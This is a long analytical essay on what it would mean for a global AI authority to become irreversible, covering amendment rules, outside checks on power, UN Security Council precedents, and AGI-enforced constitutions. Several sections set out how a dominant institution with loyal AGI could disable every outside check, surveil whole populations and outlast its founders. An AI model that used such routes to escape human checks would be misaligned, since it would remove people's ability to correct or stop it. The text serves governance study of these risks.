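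Other studies disagree about whether strict rules reduce the number of amendments. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six in which they seem to and four that found no effect. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* used data from 54 countries and found more amendments in cultures that are more individualistic and more comfortable with uncertainty.

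The results may be mixed partly because strict and lax rules don't have equal and opposite effects. A very strict rule keeps the number of amendments low whatever people want, but a contented country may make no amendments even under a lax rule. A study that tests for a steady relationship across all constitutions could easily miss this. Counting amendments also ignores their importance, since enlarging a committee counts as much as abolishing a monarchy.

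The voting threshold in an AI authority's charter is only a rough guide to how often its members will change the rules. The first such authority would have no predecessor to study, and the habits its members bring from other treaties vary a lot. But the procedure probably does matter when it is so strict that a change needs unanimity, or the consent of a few governments that benefit from the existing rules.

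### Clauses that forbid amendment

Some constitutions forbid amendments on certain subjects. Roznai (2017) reports in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* that 17% of the constitutions written between 1789 and 1944 had such clauses. The share rose to 27% for those from 1945 to 1988, and to 53% for those from 1989 to 2013. Courts in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil can strike down amendments that touch a protected subject, even if the legislature followed the correct procedure.

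Portugal removed one such protection by amendment. Its constitution of 1976, written two years after a left-wing revolution, protected the collective ownership of the means of production from amendment. By 1989 most Portuguese politicians no longer wanted this protection. The clause listing the protected subjects was not itself protected, so they amended it to remove collective ownership, and nobody asked the constitutional court whether this was allowed.

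Lawyers call the general method double amendment. A legislature first repeals the clause that forbids the change, and then makes the change. Roznai thinks courts should reject this method. On this theory, the people who make a constitution hold the primary power, and they delegate a lesser power to the legislature to amend it. The legislature is like a trustee, who cannot strike out the terms of the trust that are inconvenient. Critics answer that one generation has no right to bind another in this way. But Roznai doesn't claim that these clauses bind the people for ever, since a people can drop any of them by adopting a whole new constitution.

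Under this theory, if only an AI authority's founders can put a subject beyond amendment, a later council cannot do so through the ordinary amendment procedure, because the next council could use the same procedure to undo it. Roznai's example is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1861 to stop itself from ever abolishing slavery. The states never ratified it, but Roznai argues that a later amendment could have repealed it even if they had.

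Most protected clauses eventually lapse because the constitution containing them ends. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview by Leviton, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert gives the average life of a constitution as 19 years worldwide and 43 years in democracies. Albert also cites the constitution that John Locke wrote for Carolina in 1669, which was meant to last forever. The colony's owners rewrote it several times, and it never took full effect. Americans replaced the Articles of Confederation with a new constitution, declaring that approval by nine states would bring it into force. This broke the Articles' requirement for unanimity, but it worked because enough people accepted it.

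A clause can also lose its force without any formal act. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen accepted that a law could declare itself unrepealable, but thought it would still lose its validity if people stopped applying it. The French jurist Georges Vedel, whom Roznai quotes, observed that nobody can hand such a clause to a jailer to guard. Its protection always depends on judges, officials and soldiers, who could decide not to enforce it.

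### Time limits

*Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes entrenchment as a scale from provisional to permanent. Founders who doubt their own judgement can choose the provisional end by setting a date in the treaty for reconsidering the arrangement. Governments did this twice in the 1960s, in treaties on satellites and nuclear weapons, with very different effects.

Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation to run a global network of communications satellites under an interim agreement. An American company, Comsat, managed the network and held more than half of the votes, because the United States had most of the technology and was paying most of the bill. The agreement required a report by the start of 1969 on what should replace it. After two years of negotiation, the members signed new agreements in 1971, which took effect in 1973. These limited each member to 40%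 of the votes on the governing board, and Comsat gradually lost its role as manager. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites Intelsat as a precedent for a joint AGI project whose members would have to renegotiate its governance after some years, when AGI could help them think about it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Several governments were unwilling to make that promise permanently, so the treaty initially ran for 25 years. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, without a vote. States without nuclear weapons received some promises in return, including stronger reviews of the treaty every five years, but the treaty would never again need their agreement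 to continue. A state can still withdraw on three months' notice, though that doesn't change the rules for anyone else.

When the time came, Intelsat's members had to design a new arrangement, and many more countries had joined since 1964 and wanted a larger say. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty only had to decide how long to keep the same text, and the treaty did not give them the option of letting it lapse.

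Intelsat's interim arrangement stayed in force until the new agreements were ready, so a deadlock would have left Comsat with its majority. A founder who wants a real end date for an AI authority has to specify what happens if talks on its replacement fail. A reauthorisation clause would do this by letting the treaty lapse unless the parties renew it.

Functional entrenchment can also keep a measure in place past its end date. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in 2010. Levinson and Sachs report the view that the cuts were designed to create pressure for an extension, because taxpayers would experience the expiry as a tax rise. Members of an AI authority due to lapse after ten years would face similar pressure to extend it if companies had built their businesses around its licences.

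### A constitution that AGI enforces

Almost every way out of fixed rules so far has depended on people being able to act differently. Judges reinterpreted a text, politicians used a loophole, or officials stopped applying a rule. The AGI-enforced constitution in MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* would remove these options. A dominant power would set up this constitution in four steps.

1. **Align.** The power builds an AGI that understands the constitution, however complicated it is, and has enforcing it as its goal.
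2. **Empower.** The AGI gets the means to enforce the constitution. It might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, turn to the AGI in cases of doubt, and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.
3. **Store copies.** The power keeps copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire or bomb can destroy them all.
4. **Consult the original.** The AGIs that do the daily work keep learning, and their goals might shift as they learn. From time to time, the system reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the goals they started with.

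Nobody yet knows how to carry out the first step reliably. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people could probably solve the problem with enough time and effort, but doesn't predict that they will. A mistake in this step would be especially serious because the later steps would preserve it. For example, if the original AGI had misunderstood the constitution, consulting that AGI two centuries later would produce the same misunderstanding.

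The third step is the easiest, since digital error correction can keep stored copies accurate for an extremely long time. The fourth is the most unusual. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means. Today's judges can only argue about what the two men would have said.

Someone would first have to tell the original AGI what had changed since the charter was written. Suppose the charter limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, and a century later researchers can build the same model with a hundredth of the computing. The AGI would have to decide whether the founders cared about the limit itself or the danger it was meant to prevent, and its answer could depend on who explained the new methods to it. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes running several copies, briefing each differently, and having them discuss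 the answer. If they still disagreed, a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such questions or, in the extreme, halt philosophy and technological progress so that fewer of them arose. Halting progress would be an awkward choice for an authority whose job was to judge new kinds of AI.

With all four steps in place, Kelsen's route would close first, because the enforcers would never stop applying the rules out of boredom, sympathy or fear. Any reinterpretation would need the original AGI's agreement. New officials with new ideas would make no difference if AGIs held the important posts. A people that wanted to start again with a new constitution, as Americans did in 1787, would face an army that refused to allow it, so Vedel's clause would finally be enforced.

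MacAskill describes a further possibility, in which the wish for change also disappears. Most future beings may be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may be able to choose some of their children's preferences. A regime could then ensure that the next generation approved of it, and would need little policing to stay in power.

The constitution's own amendment procedure would remain. If it let a majority of the world's adults change any rule, the AGI would carry out their decision and protect the vote from generals who disliked the result. If the constitution allowed no amendments, its rules could not be changed. Whether a trick like Portugal's worked would depend on what the founders had told the AGI about it. In human institutions, people have often found a way round the written amendment procedure, and researchers disagree about how much the procedure matters. It would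 matter enormously under an AGI that enforced the text faithfully, because a carelessly written sentence could then stay in force as long as the authority lasted.

All this assumes a great deal of power at the start. MacAskill begins with a single dominant country, company or alliance, or a world government, and *AGI and Lock-in* also assumes a dominant institution. MacAskill thinks that two rival countries could also bind themselves to a treaty in this way, but each would have to verify that every military and police AI on the other side was loyal to the treaty. That would require understanding the inner workings of AI systems far better than anyone does now. An inspectorate that depended on its members for money and soldiers could declare its charter permanent, but it would have no army of its own to hand over to an AGI.

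## When no outside check remains

An AGI can keep a constitution in force only while no outsider can overpower it. Whether a global AI authority has unchallengeable power therefore depends on how its strength compares with that of the strongest coalition that could form against it.

An authority can be much weaker than the rest of the world combined and still face no serious opponent. Suppose, for illustration, that an authority has 30% of the world's military and economic strength and ten states have 7% each. Any five of them together could outweigh it. But if the authority can ruin any state that openly opposes it before a second state joins in, each state will wait for four others to move first, and none will move. If the states found a secure way to commit themselves in private, they could challenge the authority again, even though it had lost none of its strength. An authority could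 also become unchallengeable without growing, because the states around it gave up their armies or closed their AI companies.

Outsiders may be able to restrain an authority that they could never remove. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill considers a future in which defending territory is far easier than attacking it. No alliance could then drive an authority out of its territory, but the authority couldn't conquer the states that had refused to join, and those states could keep building their own AI. Such an authority would be safe from removal without having unchallengeable power. Splits among its leaders or disobedience by its own AI systems might also limit an authority, but outsiders can't rely on these internal limits.

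### Seven outside checks

An external check on an AI licensing body is a person, state, court or rival outside the body that can stop or correct it without its consent. At least seven kinds of check could work, and the body might be able to disable each of them.

| Check | How it could work | How the body might disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | A state leaves and lets its companies train models without a licence | Cut off the state's supply of chips |
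| Withholding money | Members stop paying their contributions | Live on licence fees |
| Courts | Judges annul a decision | Get police and officials to ignore the judges |
| Rival force | States threaten or attack the body | Build a stronger army |
| Rival technology | Another developer's AI matches the body's own | Ban or sabotage other projects |
| Popular refusal | Engineers, officials or soldiers stop work | Replace them with AI systems |
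| Publicity | Staff or journalists reveal abuses, and others respond | Keep its work secret |

Some of these overlap with the seven mechanisms of accountability that *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) identifies among states, companies and international organisations. Managers discipline their staff, states supervise the organisations they have set up, funders cut budgets, and courts apply the law. Investors and customers take their money elsewhere, similar organisations stop cooperating, and an organisation with a bad reputation loses public support.

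Armed force isn't on Grant and Keohane's list. They count something as accountability only if both sides recognise certain standards and one side's right to punish the other for breaking them. A state may restrain another by attacking it, but without any such understanding between them. This difference would matter to people living under an AI authority, because a rival power able to overthrow the authority might ignore its worst abuses and then go to war over a reasonable inspection.

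They also distinguish accountability, which works after the event, from checks and balances, which require someone else's agreement beforehand. In the American constitution, impeachment is a form of accountability and the president's veto is a check. Fear of punishment can deter abuses, but only if someone will still be able to punish the offender afterwards. If an AI authority might use its next decision to put itself beyond punishment, outsiders would need a veto over that decision.

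International organisations look quite well restrained on this account. Grant and Keohane judge bodies such as the World Bank, which critics often call unaccountable, to be more accountable than most companies, campaign groups or powerful states. Governments supervise them closely and supply much of their money. The critics do have a point, because these bodies answer mainly to powerful states, and people whose homes a World Bank project might flood have much less say. This evidence also comes from organisations that need their members, so it has the same limitation as the evidence on how long they last.

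More checks aren't always better. Grant and Keohane expected the World Bank to avoid large dams, even beneficial ones, after activists attacked it for funding them. An AI inspectorate that any member could block might fail to stop the project it was created to stop.

### What a check needs in order to work

An outside check can exist formally and still fail. It works only if the people responsible for it are independent of the body, can influence it, know what it is doing, are willing to act, and have enough time.

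Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, gives an extreme example of a check that is not independent of the power it is meant to check. Stalin was formally answerable to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, but any member who had demanded an explanation would not have lived long. An AI authority could make outsiders dependent by gentler methods. A court that relied on the authority's computers would be in a weak position to oppose it, and so would a government whose power grid, hospitals and tax office all used AI that the authority could switch off.

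Independent outsiders also need a way to hurt or stop the body. Grant and Keohane write that "those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves." They note that members of the World Trade Organization can punish one another fairly effectively when they are roughly equal in strength. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an invasion of Iraq would be legitimate. The United States invaded anyway, since it had its own army and money, and foreign criticism did not turn its public against the war.

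Information can be missing or wrong. Keohane, citing research by Charlotte Ku and Harold Jacobson, reports that before the killings in Rwanda the UN Security Council quietly rejected a Belgian request to strengthen an observer mission in the region, so few outsiders knew of the decision and could object. In 1995 the campaign group Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic held 5,000 tons of oil. The publicity badly damaged Shell, but an independent certification body later broadly confirmed the company's much lower estimate. Outsiders judging an AI authority could make either mistake, because it is hard to tell from a distance whether a model is dangerous or whether the officials who banned it were protecting a friend's company.

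Those who could punish somebody are often unwilling because they would lose something by doing it. A government that stopped paying an AI authority might lose access to cheap AI services, while other governments would share any benefit from the authority's better behaviour. Each government would therefore prefer that another one withheld payment.

The time a coalition needs to form has mattered less in the past, because institutions usually gain power slowly. If a coalition needs two years to form and an authority needs six months to become too strong for it, the coalition does not count as feasible, however strong it would eventually have been.

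Having several checks helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the seven has a 30% chance of stopping a particular abuse. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 92%. But if they all depend on whether the authority controls the chip supply, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance could be close to 30%. A designer who wants an authority to remain challengeable should therefore ask what the courts, members and rival developers all depend on, as well as how many checks there are.

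### Immunity in law and in practice

The UN Security Council shows how far legal immunity can differ from practical immunity. It can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and no court has clear authority to overrule it, but it has no army or treasury of its own.

Libya tested the legal side after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988. Three years later American prosecutors charged two Libyans, and Britain and the United States demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya replied that it was entitled to try them itself. Under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

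On 3 March 1992 Libya asked the International Court of Justice to stop the United States from pressuring it, and brought a parallel case against Britain. The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Security Council ordered Libya to comply with the demands and announced sanctions, which would last until the Council decided that Libya had complied. Britain and the United States could each veto that decision.

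The International Court of Justice rejected Libya's request by eleven votes to five in *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992). The majority reasoned that UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, and that under the UN Charter this duty overrides other treaty obligations. The Council had changed the legal position in the middle of the case, so the court would not protect whatever rights Libya had under the Montreal Convention in early March.

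But the judges called this a provisional view. The international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that the order implied a right to review the Council's actions, because the judges appeared to have considered whether its decision was binding and found that it was, whereas a court without that right would have declined to consider the question.

The International Court of Justice did not settle the question in a 1998 judgment of the same name either. It ruled by thirteen votes to two that it could hear the dispute, but left the effect of the Council's decisions for a later stage. Two of its judges disagreed about whether it should review those decisions. Stephen Schwebel argued that a court able to overrule the Security Council would itself become the highest authority on threats to peace, contrary to the Charter. He accepted that the Council must obey the law, but denied that this gave judges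 the power to enforce it. Francisco Rezek thought the court was the natural place to review political bodies because governments could not instruct it. Libya, Britain and the United States ended the litigation by agreement in 2003, so the court never decided.

Governments had meanwhile found a way to check the Council without a court ruling. African leaders met in Ouagadougou from 8 to 10 June 1998, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998). In a decision of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU, 1998), they resolved to stop applying the sanctions from September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. They stopped applying them immediately where they interfered with religious duties or humanitarian emergencies. Ten weeks later Britain and the United States accepted such a trial. *UN Lockerbie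 sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015), a post on a blog about the case, credits this change to the African decision and similar ones by the Arab League and other organisations. That is one writer's judgement, and the court's ruling that February had also strengthened Libya's position. The African leaders cited that ruling, so the court had given governments a reason to defy the Council even though it never overruled it.

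In the case of Yassin Kadi, a court got around the Council's immunity in a different way. In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council added Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, and every UN member had to freeze his assets. He got no hearing. The European Union had passed its own regulation to carry out the freeze, so Kadi challenged that regulation. A lower EU court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review something the Security Council had required. In 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, because the EU had denied him a fair chance to defend himself.

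The European judges said they were reviewing an EU law, not the Security Council's resolution. But the Council relies on others to freeze bank accounts, so a court that controls what banks must do can block the Council without claiming authority over it. The EU listed Kadi again with brief reasons, and its courts rejected those too, with the final ruling in 2013. By then the Council had created an independent ombudsperson to examine such cases, and in 2012 it took Kadi off the list. The check worked, but Kadi's assets stayed frozen for about eleven years.

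The Council depends even more on its members when it wants to use force. Ku and Jacobson studied nine countries important to UN operations, and none had ever given up command of its troops. In the late 1990s, almost two thirds of the military personnel under UN command came from countries without a seat on the Council. Those countries had no vote on what the troops should do, though they could decline to send any. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, approves the UN's budget, and members have sometimes refused to pay. The Soviet Union withheld money in the 1960s over a UN operation in the Congo, and the United States began a long dispute over its dues in the 1980s.

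An AI licensing body could have the Council's legal position and its practical weakness. Its charter might put its decisions above every other treaty and bar courts from reviewing them, but its orders would have little effect if customs officers in Taiwan or the Netherlands stopped enforcing them. If an authority had its own AI-controlled army, a world court might have an undisputed right to annul its decisions but no way to make it obey.

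### Power that nobody abuses

Suppose an unchallengeable AI authority governs well. It licenses hospitals and universities promptly, bans only dangerous models, and never takes a bribe. Its subjects might still have a complaint if freedom is the absence of domination, as the philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating or an order, but is still dominated because this treatment depends on the master's mood.

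Domination changes how people behave even when the powerful do nothing. A university that needs a licence every year, and can't appeal if the authority refuses, may hesitate to criticise the authority publicly. The officials might not have minded the criticism, but the university can't be sure, so it flatters them and keeps quiet, and the authority hears fewer complaints than it deserves.

In Pettit's view, a government that must answer to its citizens can tax them without dominating them. An external check is therefore valuable even in years when no one uses it, because the university can write its criticism knowing that a court would hear its appeal.

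The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a powerful body reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it is likely to interfere with them, so people lose little if it will almost certainly leave them alone. This seems right for a single year under officials everyone knows well. Over longer periods the two views get closer. If an authority has one chance in a thousand of turning abusive in any year, the chance that it does so within a century is nearly 10%. By then it would have different officials, and people could no longer remove them.

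It also matters who holds the check. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability to those who gave a body its power from accountability to those it affects. A licensing body could answer fully to twenty founding governments and still dominate researchers in the other 170 or so countries. It would not have unchallengeable power, because its founders could close it, but researchers in countries that had no say might find it hard to notice the difference.

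### A singleton and a decisive strategic advantage

Unchallengeable power on a world scale is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton might be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system that had taken control. It could contain elections, courts and a free press, but it would have the final say in its territory and could defeat any threat to its position.

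A global AI authority would not automatically be a singleton, because it might have the final say over AI while governments kept the final say over taxes, borders and armies. How long this division could last depends on how much of a state's strength comes from AI. If AI designs weapons, runs factories and breaks codes, a body that decides who may have it can also get its way in most other disputes.

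Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A big lead may fall short of this. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army was enormous. A country can also let a great advantage lapse, as the United States did. American leaders didn't try to conquer the world, so the episode doesn't show how close to decisive their lead was.

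### How a dominant institution could stay dominant

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask in *AGI and Lock-in* whether an institution that already dominated the world could ever lose its position to outsiders. They think it need not, with the possible exception of alien civilisations. Their argument has four premises:

1. The institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and wants to keep it.
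2. It can make as many AGI systems as it likes, and their goals remain loyal to it.
3. These systems can do every job on which its survival depends.
4. It can watch everyone else closely enough to stop any serious threat.

The third premise removes popular refusal as a check. Many rulers have fallen because soldiers or officials changed sides, or stood aside while others rebelled. If AGI systems commanded the army, ran the power stations and collected the taxes, people could harm the institution only by attacking it, not by refusing to work. Finnveden and co-authors see no fundamental barrier to one administration governing everyone, noting that China already governs nearly a fifth of humanity.

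For the fourth premise, they imagine an extreme case in which a loyal AGI watches each person all the time. By the estimates they use, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about ten dollars an hour in 2022. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall to about 19 trillion dollars after twenty years, and at the fastest, to a little over 2 trillion after ten. AGI would probably also make the world much richer, so a dominant institution could plausibly afford this. They also doubt that it would need to watch people so closely.

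The watchers wouldn't have to be perfect, because a serious plot usually takes many steps and could be discovered at any of them. If a plot has ten steps and each has a 70% chance of passing unnoticed, the whole plot has less than a 3% chance of doing so. That margin would be comfortable for a few years but useless over thousands, since about 25 such plots would give an even chance that one went undetected. Finnveden and co-authors answer that the institution would learn from every mistake it noticed and make the next plot harder. Their conclusion about millions of years relies heavily on that learning, or on an advantage in power so large that even an undetected plot would fail.

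The institution could leave people alone in most respects. It would only need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, building another institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space that it did not control. Finnveden and co-authors think it probably would not have to suppress dangerous ideas as well, because ideas that spread among humans could not turn loyal AGI systems against it.

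A licensing body would do part of this as its ordinary work, because it would decide who may build advanced AI, and a rival institution would most likely be built on another organisation's advanced AI. Finnveden and co-authors suggest that a dominant institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own, since its systems could not reliably supervise something they didn't understand. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a particular ban protected the public or the authority, and the officials might sincerely believe that it did both.

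Finnveden and co-authors are most uncertain about computer security. When there are many separate governments, a single hack rarely brings down all of them, but if one institution ran the world, a flaw shared by its systems might bring it down. Better computer security could reduce this danger, but the danger is still a reason to doubt that concentrating power always makes an institution safer.

A dominant institution could still let people vote, as an AGI-enforced constitution might. But the voters would have influence only as long as the AGI systems did what their designers intended. If the systems stopped counting the votes, nobody outside could make them start again.

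Independent societies can also weaken a regime without attacking it. Finnveden and co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A worldwide institution would face no such comparison. If it had banned AGI everywhere, its subjects could not look to another country to see whether AGI had turned out well or badly there.

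As a prediction about a global AI authority, the argument is weakest in its first premise, that the institution is dominant from the start. It therefore covers only how the institution would stay dominant. The argument also concerns what is feasible, not what is likely, and the founding it describes requires most of the world's powers to agree to arm the institution. Governments are reluctant to give up command of even a few thousand peacekeepers, so they would presumably be slow to agree to that.

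### From AGI project to world government

An institution might become dominant without such an agreement. *AGI and World Government*, a January 2026 note that Forethought labels as work in progress, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it.

The project would first have to decide whom its AGI should obey. If its governing board had final authority, including the right to change the AGI's instructions, the board would control the AGI and any later systems that the AGI helped to build. An intelligence explosion might follow, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating. This could produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human expert. Unless others stopped the project quickly, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the project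 could then automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could still choose to share its power, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

The note presents this as speculative. Progress could instead run into bottlenecks, and competitors could soon catch up. The outcome depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion, each of which would weaken a different outside check. Fast progress would leave other governments little time to notice and agree on a response. If rapid progress also lasted a long time, the project could move from somewhat better weapons to ones that no existing army could resist. Concentration means the project could manage without outsiders. For example, the owners of foreign chip factories have leverage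 over a project that must keep buying from them, but lose it once the project can make its own chips.

Outside checks also depend on what kind of organisation develops the AI. Forethought thinks that a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. A national government has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply the parts needed to make advanced chips, unless the leading country gave them copies of its AI models. These threats would be less effective against a joint project of several governments, because it would have more force of its own, might include every country in the chip supply chain, and would leave fewer states outside to oppose it.

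Forethought nevertheless prefers a joint project led by democratic governments to a national one, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. This would replace some outside checks with inside ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much the members continue to disagree. Grant and Keohane noticed the same problem in networks of national regulators. Their conflicting interests may restrain abuses, but if those interests converge, cooperation can easily become collusion against everyone else.

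Countries outside the project would have reason to act early. Forethought warns that they might steal the models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the project's facilities. An outside check can therefore be dangerous, since a missile strike on a data centre could start a war. Forethought recommends giving outsiders large benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will respect their independence. But an assurance is most credible when breaking it would harm whoever gave it, and a project with a decisive advantage might be able to break it without consequence. Outsiders would do better with something they could keep, such as copies of the models and enough chips on their own territory to run them, and they would need it before the project pulled ahead.

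### Rival technology as a check today

In late 2026 no developer is close to having a decisive lead. Several American companies build models of similar ability, and the best models that anyone can download, mostly Chinese, trail the leaders by months. Downloadable models are an unusually independent check because once thousands of people have copies, neither the developer nor a licensing body can take them back. But people still need chips to run them, and a state would need a great many to use the models against a well-equipped authority.

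A lag of a few months is reassuring only while progress is fairly steady. If the leader's AI doubles in some useful measure of ability every year and a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If AI research speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same six-month lag eventually makes the leader 64 times as capable. MacAskill makes this point without the numbers, arguing that in an intelligence explosion even a small lead could soon become decisive.

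The gap would shrink again when progress slowed, if the rival were still free to follow. A project that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have to stop the rival during the months when its advantage was greatest. A global AI authority might not need to win a race, because its members could have given it the legal power to halt every other project on the first day. The downloaded models would still exist, but they would become less useful as a check each year if the authority kept improving its own AI while nobody else was allowed to improve theirs.

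## How the three senses come apart

An authority could use a head start in AI to become too powerful for any rival to challenge, but still rewrite its rules every year and eventually vote to close itself down. Unchallengeable power therefore guarantees neither fixed rules nor survival. Likewise, showing only that a body will survive, or only that nobody can change its rules, does not establish the other two kinds of irreversibility.

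### Inferences that fail

A body's survival doesn't show that it has power, though people often infer this. The Arab Maghreb Union still has a secretariat, but the union rarely if ever meets and no government needs to fear it. Survival doesn't show that a body's rules are fixed either, since the OECD survived by taking on new work.

An organisation can also change while its charter stays the same. According to *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), researchers miss a lot if they record only whether an organisation exists, or only formal changes such as new members and revised charters.

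Fixed rules don't give a body power over those who want to escape them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. Any amendment would need the consent of all five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions didn't stop its programme. None of these governments needed to amend the treaty. An AI licensing body could be in the same position if its charter required unanimity for amendments but let any member leave on a year's notice and buy chips elsewhere. If half the members left, the charter would still apply unchanged to the rest.

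Rules can also outlast the institution that administered them. When governments agreed in 1994 to set up the World Trade Organization, they replaced the institutions of a 1947 trade agreement but kept its rules. A treaty with no end date can still end. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1987 that banned most of their medium-range nuclear missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the ban.

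An all-powerful ruler can still change policies. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI in the 1950s to closely imitate him, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, the regime could last indefinitely. But Stalin could change course. The Soviet Union opposed Nazi Germany for most of the 1930s, then signed a pact with it in August 1939, and communist parties abroad had to reverse their line within weeks. A government of copies could do the same as often as it liked. Its deeper aims, such as holding on to power, would probably stay the same. Anyone who calls such a regime irreversible should therefore say whether they mean its policies or its aims.

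A ruler can also step down. The Roman general Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, rewrote the constitution, and resigned within a few years. Other politicians had undone much of his work by 70 BC. Romans who wanted the dictatorship to end were lucky that he resigned, because they had no way to force him out.

A body must exist to hold power, but holding power today doesn't imply that it will exist next year. The table shows the positions an authority might be in fifty years after its founding. Where the authority no longer exists but unchallengeable power remains, someone or something else must hold that power.

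| Body survives | Rules fixed | Power unchallengeable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An authority whose AGI enforces a constitution that allows no amendments |
| Yes | Yes | No | A treaty body that needs unanimity to change its charter, but whose members can leave |
| Yes | No | Yes | A council that dominates the world and changes its policies at will |
| Yes | No | No | A dormant regional union, or the OECD |
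| No | Yes | Yes, in other hands | AI systems that still enforce the treaty of a dissolved authority |
| No | Yes | No | A ban in a treaty that only unanimity can amend, after the inspectorate has closed |
| No | No | Yes, in other hands | A ruler who abolishes the authority but keeps its AI-controlled army |
| No | No | No | The League of Nations |

### When the founders have gone

AI systems that keep running after their authority is dissolved are the hardest case to classify. Suppose governments found an authority in 2035 to enforce a limit on AI training. They give its AI systems control of the chip factories and enough armed drones to shut down any illegal data centre. The authority's council can change the limit by a two-thirds vote. In 2060 the members dissolve the authority, including its council. But the AI systems have instructions to enforce the limit until the council changes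 it, so they keep enforcing it after the council is gone.

Dissolving the body left the members worse off, because it turned the limit into a fixed rule. A two-thirds vote could have lifted the limit before the dissolution, but nobody can lift it now because the systems recognised only that body's votes.

Whether anything "survives" depends on what we count. The legal entity and the staff are gone, so most researchers would count the organisation as dead, but the equipment and the work remain. Political scientists already study the "afterlives" of major organisations (Dijkstra et al., 2023, *Governance abhors a vacuum*). But when a human organisation closes, its work continues only if other people take it up, whereas the drones keep working without anyone deciding that they should.

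It is harder to say who holds the power. The former members don't, since they can't stop the enforcement. The founders no longer rule through their machines, since they couldn't change the limit now even if they were all alive and in agreement. The AI systems have the force, and they also decide doubtful cases, such as whether the limit covers a kind of chip that nobody had thought of in 2035. The more of these cases there are, the more the systems govern in their own right. An engineer who had secretly kept a password that switches them off would hold more power than any government. A practical test is whether anyone could stop the enforcement tomorrow. If nobody could, the power is unchallengeable and no person holds it.

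The three senses of "irreversible" are enough to describe enforcement that outlives the authority that built it, if we apply them to the machinery as well as to the legal entity. The machinery is irreversible in all three senses, because it still exists and nobody can change its rules or stop it, while the authority is irreversible in none of them.

The three senses leave out effects that need no enforcement. MacAskill considers a future in which people settle other star systems that are far easier to defend than to attack. If an authority auctioned the star systems and then closed, the richest bidders at the time might keep them indefinitely. The authority would not survive, no rule would need enforcing, and no single owner would dominate the others. This outcome would be a lock-in, but calling the authority irreversible would be confusing.

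### Three designs and their clauses

A design can guard against one kind of irreversibility while risking another, as three texts show. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments signed in 1956, is an obvious model for an AI inspectorate. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English treaty for a joint project to build AGI, and presents it as work in progress.

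| Clause | IAEA Statute | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
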